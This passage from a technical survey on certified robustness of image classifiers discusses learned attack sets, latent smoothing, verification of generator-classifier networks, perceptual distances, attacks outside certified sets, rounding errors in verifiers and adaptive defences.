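The sufficient likelihood property requires that a random draw from the set produce the real altered picture with at least a stated probability. This matters for training models on random samples from the set. A certificate covers every member of the set, however rare, so it needs only the necessary subset property.

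Wong and Kolter prove that a low training loss leads to both properties. For necessary subsets, suppose the squared error for one pair averages E over the encoder's random draws, and take a ball that holds half of those draws. If every point in the ball had an error above 2E, the average would exceed E, so at least one point has an error of 2E or less. The penalty limits how far the encoder's distribution can be from the prior network's, so this point cannot be far from the prior mean either. It lies in T(x) if ε is at least

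Br + √(K₁ + K₂ + …),

where r is the radius of the ball in standard deviations, each Kᵢ limits the penalty for one latent number, and B limits how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior network's.

The theorem covers only pairs with a low loss, so it gives no guarantee for a new photograph until someone has measured the loss on it. It also requires a radius of more than 35 for a pair with the average test loss in the corruption experiments below, but the set in those experiments has radius 28. Measured errors are therefore better evidence of coverage than the theorem.

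For sufficient likelihood, the theorem bounds the average error over the whole set, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the penalty and the radius. Neither theorem limits the worst output. Wong and Kolter point out that a function with a small average can still be very large in one small region, so the generator may produce a few absurd pictures. These can make a certificate impossible to obtain, though they do not make it unsound.

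Wong and Kolter choose ε using pairs held out of training. For each pair, they measure how far the encoder's mean is from the prior network's, in standard deviations, and they set ε to the largest of these distances. They prefer a set that is too large to one that leaves out real changes.

### Smoothing in the latent space

For a fixed clean picture, the generator followed by the classifier forms a single program that takes u and returns a label. Randomized smoothing works with any program, so the defender can add the Gaussian noise to u instead of to the pixels. The usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of this noise, is then a bound on the length of u. In the fog example, σ = 1.6 and p = 0.9 give a radius of 2.05, which covers the whole set.

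This guarantee has the same weakness as the simple argument for rotated pictures. It covers votes centred on the attacker's u, and the defender needs the clean picture to take such a vote. A deployed system receives the altered picture, and Wong and Kolter's prediction procedure applies the generator to that. Suppose the attacker submits a photograph with 50% fog. The certificate covers a vote over pictures with about 50% fog, but the deployed system adds about 30% fog to the submitted photograph, so it votes over pictures with about 65% fog.

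The two votes would agree if the generator were resolvable, meaning that two changes in a row were equivalent to a single change. Nothing in the training ensures this. The certificate shows that the vote is stable as the latent vector changes, but it does not guarantee that the system people use is robust.

### Corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter trained a generator on CIFAR-10 images with twelve kinds of corruption at the highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Their rule for choosing the radius gave 28, although half of the real corruptions lie within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The mildest changes have the shortest latent vectors. At radius 5, the set contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression and excludes fog, frost and snow.

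They also trained a classifier adversarially, by searching the latent ball for damaging corruptions. Under attack at radius 3.9, it classified 66.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 37.2% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted pictures and 17.8% for one with ordinary training. On the real corruptions, it scored 90.3%, slightly better than the 87.7% scored by the classifier trained on them.

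The certified results come from separate classifiers, trained with latent noise.

| Noise σ | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0.0% |

The 86.7% at radius 2.7 may be a misprint, because it equals the clean accuracy and would mean that every correctly classified picture had a certificate. The best result at radius 3.9 is 39.4%. That radius leaves out fog, frost and snow, so the certificates are little evidence of robustness to weather effects.

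The zeros at radius 10.2 are less surprising. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 3.19, only a unanimous vote could certify that radius. The noise is also very large. The latent vector has about 500 numbers, so noise of this size has a typical length of about 71, and most votes come from pictures far outside the learned set. (Wong and Kolter give the length as about 23, which would be right for σ = 1.)

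The lighting experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. No lighting condition counts as the clean one, so the generator learned from random pairs of pictures of the same scene. At the radius used, 17, the worst pictures have dark shadows that begin to hide objects. Accuracy under attack was 27.1% with training on the photographs themselves and 35.4% with adversarial training. The smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly and had a certified accuracy of 12.4% at radius 7.35, a radius that contains half of the real lighting changes.

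These figures are low, but there was no hand-written attack space for indoor lighting to compare them with. Wong and Kolter also tested their method on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, and acknowledge that where a formula gives the exact set, it will always be better than a learned approximation.

### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

Smoothing treats the generator as a black box. But the generator is a neural network, so a defender can also connect its output to the classifier's input and verify the two as one network. This network takes the latent vector as input, and the attack set becomes an ordinary norm ball, which existing verifiers accept.

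Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) do this with generators of Wong and Kolter's type in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. The work is also a chapter of co-author Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). Unlike latent smoothing, this method certifies the plain classifier on every picture the generator can produce, so the certificate applies directly to the altered picture that a deployed system receives.

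Earlier attempts had assumed that both networks were piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Image generators usually end in sigmoid units, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. A generator for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them, one for each brightness value. Wu and colleagues handle them as follows:

1. They enclose each sigmoid curve between two straight lines and run a verifier for piecewise linear networks. If it finds a proof, the picture has a certificate.
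2. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample. They check whether its values lie on the true curves. If they do, the classifier really does fail.
3. If not, they add a bent line that touches the true curve and excludes the false counterexample, then run the verifier again.

For instance, the straight lines may allow an output of 0.7 for an input of 0, where the true sigmoid gives 0.5. A bound of two line segments that meet at 0.5 rules this out. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude a false counterexample. The method adds detail only where it is necessary for a proof, which keeps the problem small.

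They tried to certify 100 correctly classified pictures for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture.

| Change | Certified, radius 0.1 | Certified, radius 0.2 | Certified, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation, digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear, digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Blur, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |

A radius of 0.1 probably covers only a small part of the real variation. If a latent vector had only one number, and real changes followed the standard normal distribution, about 8% of them would lie within 0.1 of the mean and 38% within 0.5. With more latent numbers, these shares would be smaller. Each generator scales its latent space differently, so a latent radius is meaningful only when reported with the share of real examples that fall within it.

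Verification also revealed differences between classifiers that sampling missed. Two training methods gave digit classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on sheared digits from the generator, 78.7% and 79.5%. But at radius 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify 37.0% of correctly classified digits for one and 73.8% for the other. They certified the highest share, 86.6%, for a classifier trained on the generator's outputs.

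The main practical limit is that the verifier could handle only classifiers smaller than standard image networks. Later work has extended the idea to other systems. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a driving controller and verifies whole regions of the latent space, grouped by the action the controller should take. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, verify a chain of networks that compress, transmit and interpret data, with a noise generator as the attacker. They obtained guarantees for 44% of 600 properties.

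More realistic generators are harder to verify. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many steps, to make changes such as recolouring the car ahead or adding a dust storm on Mars. Its tests find failures and the features that cause them, but give no certificates. Each denoising step runs a large network, so the full model is far beyond what Wu and colleagues could verify.

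Smoothing has no such size limit. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to two large image generators, StyleGAN and BigGAN. They add latent noise and also randomly switch named concepts, such as a visible feature of a bird, on or off. They then certify how many concepts can be switched without changing the label. A radius of two concepts is easier for a user to interpret than a latent distance of 3.9. But they test only generated pictures and state that they do not claim a universal guarantee.

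### Learned perceptual distances

One can also learn a distance from data instead of a generator. The attack set is then a ball of pictures that are similar to x, as measured by a trained network. The best-known distance of this kind is LPIPS, which runs both pictures through a fixed image network, scales the network's internal values at each position to length one, and adds up their weighted squared differences. The weights are learned from people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

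In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) gave what they believe are the first certificates for LPIPS. Their classifier stores a set of prototypes for each label and returns the label of the prototype nearest to the input. They use the square root of the LPIPS sum, which is a Euclidean distance between two lists of network values and so satisfies the triangle inequality.

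The proof uses only that inequality. Suppose the nearest prototype with the right label is 0.3 away and the nearest with a wrong label is 0.7 away. If the attacker moves the picture by less than 0.2, the right prototype is still less than 0.5 away and every wrong one is still more than 0.5 away. In general, the certified radius is half the difference between the two distances.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that this classifier has an accuracy of 80.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. An adversarially trained network in an earlier study had an accuracy of 71.6% on unaltered pictures and 9.8% under attack.

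The proof is easy because the classifier and the attack space use the same distance. Whether the ball contains the right pictures depends on the network behind LPIPS, which can itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples. A change too small for a person to notice might move a picture far enough in LPIPS distance to leave the certified ball.

*LipSim* (2023) builds a perceptual distance from a 1-Lipschitz network. This distance between two pictures never exceeds their ℓ2 distance, so a LipSim ball always contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. *LipSim* uses this bound to certify the distance's own judgements of which of two pictures is closer to a third. The bound does not guarantee that the ball matches human perception.

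### Sets built from neighbouring pictures

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 training pictures most similar to each picture and measure how these vary. This requires neither pairs nor a generator. They then smooth with Gaussian noise that is larger in directions where these neighbours vary more. The certified set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. If the neighbours have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a certified radius of 0.64 standard deviations allows a change of up to 0.128 in the first direction or 0.0064 in the second.

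Niazi and colleagues certified a smile classifier on CelebA, a collection of portraits. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise in every pixel. The comparison is uneven because the same σ gives much smaller changes in their method, as they acknowledge. Both figures come from 100 pictures and include any certificate, however small its radius.

A larger problem is that the ellipsoid can include changes that should affect the label. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise changes hair, skin tone and eye shape, but also opens mouths and alters smiles. A smile detector should change its answer when the smile changes, so a certificate that it never does is not always desirable. The variation among neighbours does not distinguish these changes from ones that should leave the label the same. Pairs avoid this problem if whoever collects them makes sure that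 the label stays the same.

The certificate also assumes that the noise keeps the shape measured at the original picture. An altered picture may have different neighbours, so a deployed system that measured the shape again from that picture could take a different vote from the one certified. Wong and Kolter's smoothing has the same gap.

### The generator's outputs and the real world

A certificate for a learned set covers only the pictures the generator can produce, and these do not include pictures of real fog. In the corruption experiment, the average squared error between a real corrupted picture and its match in the set was 0.005 per pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 for a whole picture. If the values were first standardised, as is common, the distance is still around 1, twice the usual attack radius of 0.5. A classifier could therefore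 be right on every picture in the set and wrong on the real one. To close this gap, a defender would also have to certify a ball around each output, as Li, Weber and colleagues did for interpolation error in rotations.

Held-out data measure coverage on average, so they cannot show whether the learned set covers every possible attack. The lighting test set has 30 scenes. Even if the generator had covered every lighting change in all of them, it could still fail to cover as many as one scene in ten, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that new scenes arrive at random, whereas an attacker would look for the exceptions. A kind of change that was absent from the data may be outside the set entirely.

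Wu and colleagues call the dependence on the generator an obvious limitation, but argue that verification helps to expose it. When a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample picture that a person can inspect. The classifier is at fault if the picture shows a plausible foggy street, while the generator needs more training if it shows nonsense. But if the generator leaves out the fog that would fool the classifier, the proof succeeds and there is no counterexample to inspect.

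A stronger reply is that hand-written sets also miss some real variation. Wu and colleagues note that mismatches between a formal specification and reality are common in verification and often unavoidable. The formula for rotation turns a flat picture, whereas tilting a real camera also brings new scenery into the frame. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a clear photo of a street contains no picture of that street in thick fog. Wong and Kolter publish an error for their learned sets, but people who use hand-written sets rarely measure how much real variation those sets miss.

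This is a fair answer to anyone who considers formulas safe and learned sets unsafe. But a defender could use the same pairs to test a hand-written set, so measurement is not an advantage specific to learning. Formulas also make it easier to see what a set leaves out, since a reader can tell this from "up to ten degrees" but not from a latent radius of 28.

How much the gap matters depends on whether an attacker chooses the change. Changes in weather are not chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so average coverage is a reasonable measure for them, though a plain accuracy test on foggy photographs may then provide most of the needed information without a certificate. A certificate adds most when rare failures have serious consequences or when someone is looking for them, but average coverage is least reassuring in those cases.

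## When the certified set is not the set that matters

A learned attack set can leave out the fog that would fool a classifier, and a set with an exact formula can also leave out attacks that would fool it. A certificate covers T(x), but the people who rely on a classifier care about what an attacker will actually do and whether the answer is right, so a correct proof can fail to give them the assurance they need.

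### Attacks outside the certified set

Suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 certificate of radius 3.0, the largest radius in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues. Changing every brightness value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12. A viewer would hardly notice it, but it is four times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this gap in *Breaking Certified Defenses*. Their attack makes large changes that still look natural because they are mostly smooth shifts in colour, like a shadow falling across the picture. It also moves the picture well inside the region of a wrong label, so that the certification method issues a certificate for that label. The certificate is valid because all the pictures close to the altered one get the same wrong label, but the original photograph is not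 one of those pictures.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured how much robustness defences lose outside the attack sets they were designed for. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks included changes within ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to an image's compressed data. None of the networks had seen all of these attacks in training. All 16 defences rely on training and issue no certificates, so the results reflect actual vulnerability rather than failed proofs.

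The benchmark scores a network by its competitiveness ratio. For each attack, this is the network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a standard reference network trained against exactly that attack, times 100. If the defended network gets 20% of images right and the reference network gets 50%, the ratio is 40. An attack that is hard for all networks therefore does not lower the score by itself.

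The best average ratio over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Dai and colleagues later cited this figure as 3.3% robustness, which is slightly too high. The ratio is a percentage of the reference network's accuracy, so the defended network's accuracy on that attack was at most 3.3%, and if the reference network scored 50%, it was 1.65%. Both are below the 10% that random guessing among ten labels would score.

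The network with the best average was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, so training on norm balls carries over to many other changes. It carries over least to attacks that move pixels, such as elastic distortions, on which no network had an average ratio above 38.48. In further experiments, extra training data raised the best average to 69.14 but hardly affected the worst case. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became less robust to elastic distortions and more robust to everything else.

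There is little sign that the worst case has improved since. In April 2026, *Auto-ART* still ranked it first among five research gaps, based on the 2023 result. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares a newer training method with others on the benchmark, but by their average ratios. The experiments with extra data and longer training show that the average can improve while the worst case stays the same or even falls.

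### Changes that alter the true label

An attack set can also be too large. Suppose a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and "The film is not good" is certified against edits of up to six characters. Deleting "not" and a space takes four edits, so the certificate guarantees that the program will call "The film is good" a negative review.

Patches can have the same effect. If the permitted patch is large enough to cover the first digit on a speed limit sign, it can change "30" to "80". A classifier certified against patches of that size provably labels both images "30", which is wrong for the second.

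A certificate guarantees that the decision is constant, meaning that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in T(x). Users want the decision to be correct, meaning that f(x′) = y(x′) for every x′ in T(x), where y(x′) is the true label of x′. A constant decision is correct throughout T(x) only if the classifier is right about x and the true label is the same everywhere in T(x). To compute certified accuracy, one checks whether the classifier is right about x but assumes that the true label is constant.

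In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied inputs that violate this assumption. In these invariance-based adversarial examples, the true label changes but the prediction does not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The researchers altered handwritten digits by amounts that certified models provably withstand, and human labellers saw a different digit in some of the results. The models still gave the original labels, as their certificates guaranteed.

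For such inputs, a larger certified radius is worse. Suppose a picture counts as "day" when its average brightness is at least 0.5, and the attacker may shift the brightness by up to 0.1. The attacker can then darken a photograph from 0.54 to 0.44, which counts as "night". Any classifier with a correct certificate for the original photograph gets the darkened one wrong. If the test data also contain a night photograph with an average of 0.46, the two attack sets overlap, so no classifier can have correct certificates for both.

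Giving every input the same radius, as is usual, makes the problem worse. The map T could assign smaller sets to inputs close to a true boundary, but that would require knowing where the boundary is. For photographs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the true label probably changes very rarely. The danger is greater for simple images with large radii and for text, where one short word can reverse the meaning.

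### What a certificate tells a deployed system

Laboratory tests use clean inputs with known labels, but a deployed system has neither. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base their criticism on this difference in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate does not show whether the label is right or whether someone has already altered the input, because altered inputs can have certificates too. They conclude that the only reliable information a system gets from a certification method is that an input has no certificate, and warn that certified defences may amount to "security theater".

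This conclusion is too strong if the attacker is limited to the stated set. For a norm ball, a certificate for the received picture also covers the clean original. The classifier may still be wrong about the original, but the attacker has not changed its answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant when the attacker is bounded in this way. Their argument is therefore strongest when the attacker can leave T(x), as Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein did, so it concerns how well T describes the attacker.

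Certificates can also help an attacker. If a system publishes a certified radius of 0.4 for an input, the attacker can skip smaller changes and start searching just beyond 0.4. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They also point out that a radius means little by itself. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2 might contain every picture in one collection and only a single picture in another. Someone choosing a method also needs to know how much time and memory it takes to run, which is hard to compare across methods. Randomized smoothing requires many runs of the network, but these can take place on separate processors, each with only enough memory for the network itself. Interval bound propagation may need only one pass, but its memory use limits the size of the network. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on shared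 problems and hardware, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none. They reply that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections, which makes the whole system less secure. That is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, and not with observations of people who use certified classifiers. Even if they are right, the obvious remedy is to state the attack set with every reported certificate.

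### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even when T(x) is the right set, rounding may make the computer certify a slightly different one.

Suppose a computer rounds to three decimal places. A linear classifier with weights of Euclidean length 3 gives a picture a score of 2. The true certified radius is 2/3, which the computer rounds up to 0.667. A change of length 0.667 can lower the score by 2.001, which flips the answer even though the program certified that length.

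Real computers keep about 16 digits, so the gap is usually tiny, and ordinary attack procedures miss it. Jin and colleagues search for it in three steps:

1. They find the direction in which the label changes soonest. For a linear classifier this is the direction of the weights. For a ReLU network they use the weights of the flat-sided region around the input, and update them when the search crosses into another region.
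2. They move in that direction as far as the computed radius allows.
3. They try thousands of nearby points that the computer can represent, and check whether any of them changes the label without exceeding the radius.

On linear classifiers for handwritten digits, the search succeeded for up to 23.24% of images when the length of the change was also measured with ordinary computer arithmetic. The highest rate fell to 0.16% when a guaranteed upper limit on the length was used instead. Most of the apparent violations in this experiment therefore came from underestimating the length.

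For neural networks, Jin and colleagues found a change that flips the label, then tested whether a verifier would certify a ball that reaches exactly that far. A sound verifier would not, because the ball includes that change. One verifier, which uses a commercial optimisation program, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 digits, or about 16%. Another, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078. Randomized smoothing failed on up to 21% of images, although its stated error probability was 0.1%. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the network tests with the stricter measure of length, so these rates may also overstate the problem.

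Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified radius does not reliably protect against rounding error, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. With inputs in the billions, Jin and colleagues produced errors of around a thousand. They also report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier that remains open to attack within its certified radius even after that radius is reduced by 0.1.

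Jin and colleagues repair this with interval arithmetic. The three-digit computer would calculate that the radius lies between 0.666 and 0.667, and report 0.666. A change of that length lowers the score by at most 1.998, so the certificate holds. The repair reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to zero under both measures of length. Jin and colleagues prove that it works for any certification method whose operations all have interval versions, but they demonstrated it only on linear classifiers.

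A violation in the thirteenth decimal place hardly matters to a defender who chose the radius by rough judgement, but it matters to anyone who treats the certificate as a proof. Larger errors are also possible. These errors come from the software, so a better description of the attack set would not remove them. Cullen and colleagues suggest developing certification software the way the OpenDP project develops privacy software, with open code and formal checks of both code and proofs.

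### The obstacles that remain with a perfect description

If the main obstacle to certification were a missing description of the attack set, certification should go well wherever the description is exact. The ℓ∞ ball has had an exact description from the start, so it can test this.

In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the best certified accuracy on handwritten digits is 98.53% at a radius of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the best certified accuracy is 28.19% at a radius of 1/255. The formula for the attack set is the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the data, the networks and the proofs.

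*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) separates some of these causes. For each task, De Palma trained one network adversarially, then used it as the teacher for a second network of the same design. He trained the second network to match the teacher's internal values while also training it on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. The table compares the two networks, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test images.

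| Task and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified training | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified training | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial training | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
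| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Certified training | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

Computing time is part of the obstacle for the adversarially trained networks. The verifier had 600 seconds per image, and its bounds were too loose to finish most proofs in that time. At that limit, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one after another could take 69 days.

Certified training makes the proofs much easier but lowers ordinary accuracy, by 23 percentage points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tighter proofs would then gain very little, as in the results of Melis and colleagues at that radius, because the network misclassifies 45% of unaltered images and is vulnerable to attack on many of the rest.

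Loose bounds and lost accuracy are connected because the training sacrifices accuracy to make the bounds tight. Melis and colleagues note that training on tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training on simple intervals, although tighter bounds might be expected to reduce the loss of accuracy. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training objective jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to optimise.

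Recent gains have been small. By using a teacher, De Palma raised average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 63.51% to 64.43%, and ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by 0.16 points, within the margin of error.

A better description of the attack set could even lower these figures. Suppose someone specified exactly which pictures look the same as a given photograph, and this set contained the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Any certificate for the new set would also cover the ball, so a defence's certified accuracy on the new set could be no higher than on the ball, where the best result in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%. Each certificate would guarantee more but would be harder to obtain.

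How much the lack of a formal description holds back certified defences depends on the kind of attack. A more exact description raises certified accuracy when it excludes changes that the attacker cannot make, as it does for rotations. For paraphrases, the defender has no description to certify against, so loose bounds and lost accuracy do not yet matter. The lack of a description cannot explain the low certified accuracy for norm balls, which make up most of the published results.

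### The case for norm balls

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues defended the use of norm balls as a well-defined exercise. Anyone can check whether an altered picture lies in the ball, so a single successful attack can disprove a claim of robustness. Two research groups can also compare their results without arguing about what counts as a small change.

Norm balls are also relevant to more realistic attackers. If a realistic attack set contains a small norm ball, a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails on the realistic set. For example, a defence that cannot protect a photograph against changes of 2/255 cannot protect it against all the changes a viewer would overlook.

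A change that makes a network more robust within norm balls can make it less robust to other attacks. Earlier research found that larger networks were more robust within norm balls. But in the *MultiRobustBench* experiments, two smaller networks generally did better across the nine types of attack than two larger ones, apparently because the larger ones had adapted too closely to the attacks they had seen. Norm balls are good for testing certification methods, but they are a poor substitute for finding out what attackers can do.

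### Adapting to new attacks

Dai and colleagues draw a different lesson from the worst-case results. They doubt that any single model can withstand every attack that people will invent, so they want defenders to plan for updating the model after deployment. They call a defence adversarially resilient if it meets four conditions whenever a new attack appears:

- Its error on earlier attacks stays below a threshold δₖ.
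- Its error on the new attack stays below a looser threshold δᵤ.
- Within a short time Δt, an updated model brings the error on all the attacks, including the new one, below δₖ.
- Its error on unaltered inputs stays low throughout.

Suppose δₖ is 30%, δᵤ is 60% and Δt is two days, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with the new method. The defence would still count as resilient if as many as 1,200 attempts succeeded before the update and as many as 300 a day succeeded after it.

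In the full version of the problem, the defender learns about a new attack only from the altered inputs that reach the system. These come without true labels or clean originals, and the defender may have very few of them. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can send misleading ones to damage it. A model trained to resist a new attack may also lose its resistance to an old one.

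Dai and colleagues therefore also propose an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the formulation of each new attack space, for example from a published paper. The defender again needs a description, but later and in a weaker form, since retraining needs only a program that produces the altered inputs.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, describe their defence as the first designed for this easier version. They train a network against one attack for 100 passes through the data, then adjust it for ten passes each time a new attack appears. In both stages they add a penalty for how far an attack can move the network's scores from those for the clean input.

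Their theorem explains why this might help. If one attack can move the scores by at most 0.5 and another by at most 0.3, the scores under the two attacks differ by at most 0.8. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between scores, the losses also differ by at most 0.8. The theorem applies this reasoning to averages over the data and adds an allowance for sampling error.

Before an attack appears, however, nobody knows how far it can move the scores, so the theorem gives no advance limit on the damage from a new attack. The penalty in the initial training reduces the 0.5 for the known attack but guarantees nothing about the 0.3 for the unknown one. The evidence that the penalty helps is experimental. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report a gain of 5.48% in accuracy on the union of ℓ2 changes, small pixel displacements and colour shifts.

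Adapting in this way gives up the main advantage of a certificate, which is that it covers every attack within T(x), including those nobody has invented yet. A resilient defence lets some attacks succeed and relies on someone noticing them. That may be acceptable for a social media filter, where one harmful post among thousands does limited damage. It is less acceptable for face authentication, which Dai and colleagues also list as an application, because a single impostor may do all the damage before the defence is updated.

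A defender could combine the two approaches by certifying the network against the attack sets that someone has described and adapting to the rest. But a certificate applies to only one network, and every update changes the network. An update that takes ten passes through the data might need weeks of verification before anyone knew the network's new certified accuracy.

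## What a description of a non-norm attack set must provide

Dai and colleagues ask for better formulations of attack spaces but do not specify what a good one would contain. The certification methods suggest an answer, because each method needs particular facts about T(x). Together with what users need in order to rely on a certificate, they point to eight requirements:

1. a test of whether a given input belongs to T(x)
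2. an enclosure that a computer can handle, or a way to find the largest value of a weighted sum over T(x)
3. for smoothing, parameters on which random noise acts predictably
4. a measure of attack strength
5. rules for unions and compositions
6. a reason to think that the true label stays the same throughout T(x)
7. evidence that T(x) covers what attackers do
8. a definition in the computer's own arithmetic

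This list is a synthesis, not a published standard, and no single proof uses every item. For example, a proof doesn't need a membership test, but without one nobody can tell whether a successful attack refutes the defender's claim.

### Testing membership

To test whether a picture belongs to a norm ball, one subtracts the original and measures the difference. For a patch attack, one checks whether all the changed pixels fit inside one square of the permitted size. Learned sets are harder to test because membership is proved by finding a latent vector that produces the picture, and failing to find one does not rule out membership. There is no agreed test for the set of all paraphrases.

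A membership test alone rarely supports a proof, because the defender needs to know something about the attack set as a whole. Suppose a program can check whether any CIFAR-10 picture is in the set. After a million pictures fail the test, the defender still cannot rule out that the next one is in the set, and so cannot put a box around the set.

### Bounding the whole set

For linear classifiers, theory shows almost exactly how much the defender needs to know about the attack set. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) studies attack sets through a separation oracle, a procedure that takes the original input x and another input z. The oracle either confirms that z belongs to the attack set T(x) or returns a flat boundary through z that has all of T(x) on one side. If T(x) is an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around x and z is at distance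 0.7 from x, the oracle can return the boundary through z perpendicular to the line from x to z.

An efficient separation oracle is enough to certify a linear classifier. Dents or gaps in T(x) do not matter, because a linear classifier is as robust on the convex hull as on the set itself. The defender can therefore search the hull for a misclassified input as follows:

1. Draw an ellipsoid large enough to contain T(x), and test its centre.
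2. If the centre belongs to T(x) and the classifier gets it wrong, the search has found an attack.
3. Otherwise, either the oracle or the classifier's own boundary supplies a plane that rules out half of the ellipsoid. Draw a smaller ellipsoid around the other half and repeat.
4. If the ellipsoid becomes too small to contain an attack at the stated numerical precision, the input has a certificate.

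The number of oracle calls grows with d²b, where d is the number of input values and b is the bits of precision. For a CIFAR-10 image, d² alone is more than nine million, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but does not offer a practical method. For a norm ball, the dual norm gives the answer in one step.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues also prove a converse. An efficient procedure that determines whether any given linear classifier is right on all of a convex set T(x) yields a separation oracle for that set, with some allowance for error near the edge. To test whether z belongs to T(x), one can use the procedure to look for a linear classifier that gives one label to all of T(x) and the other label to z. Such a classifier exists if and only if z lies outside the set.

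Anyone who can efficiently certify every linear classifier on a convex set can also describe that set approximately. The description can be a program instead of a formula. For linear classifiers, this result supplies the argument that Dai and colleagues leave out.

The result extends to a linear classifier applied to features computed from the input, such as the last layer of a two-label neural network. The defender then needs a separation oracle for the convex hull of the feature values that the attacker can produce. An exact formula for T(x) does not provide one. For example, the ℓ∞ ball is a box, but several ReLU layers can turn it into a shape with a very large number of faces. Interval bound propagation encloses that shape in another box instead of describing it.

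DeepG computes linear bounds that enclose the rotated versions of a picture. No such computable enclosure exists for the set of all pictures that a person would still call a cat.

### Noise, strength and combinations

Smoothing is simplest when the transformation is resolvable, meaning that two transformations in a row are equivalent to a single transformation of the same kind. Brightness shifts without clipping are resolvable, but the changes made by a generator trained on fog may not be.

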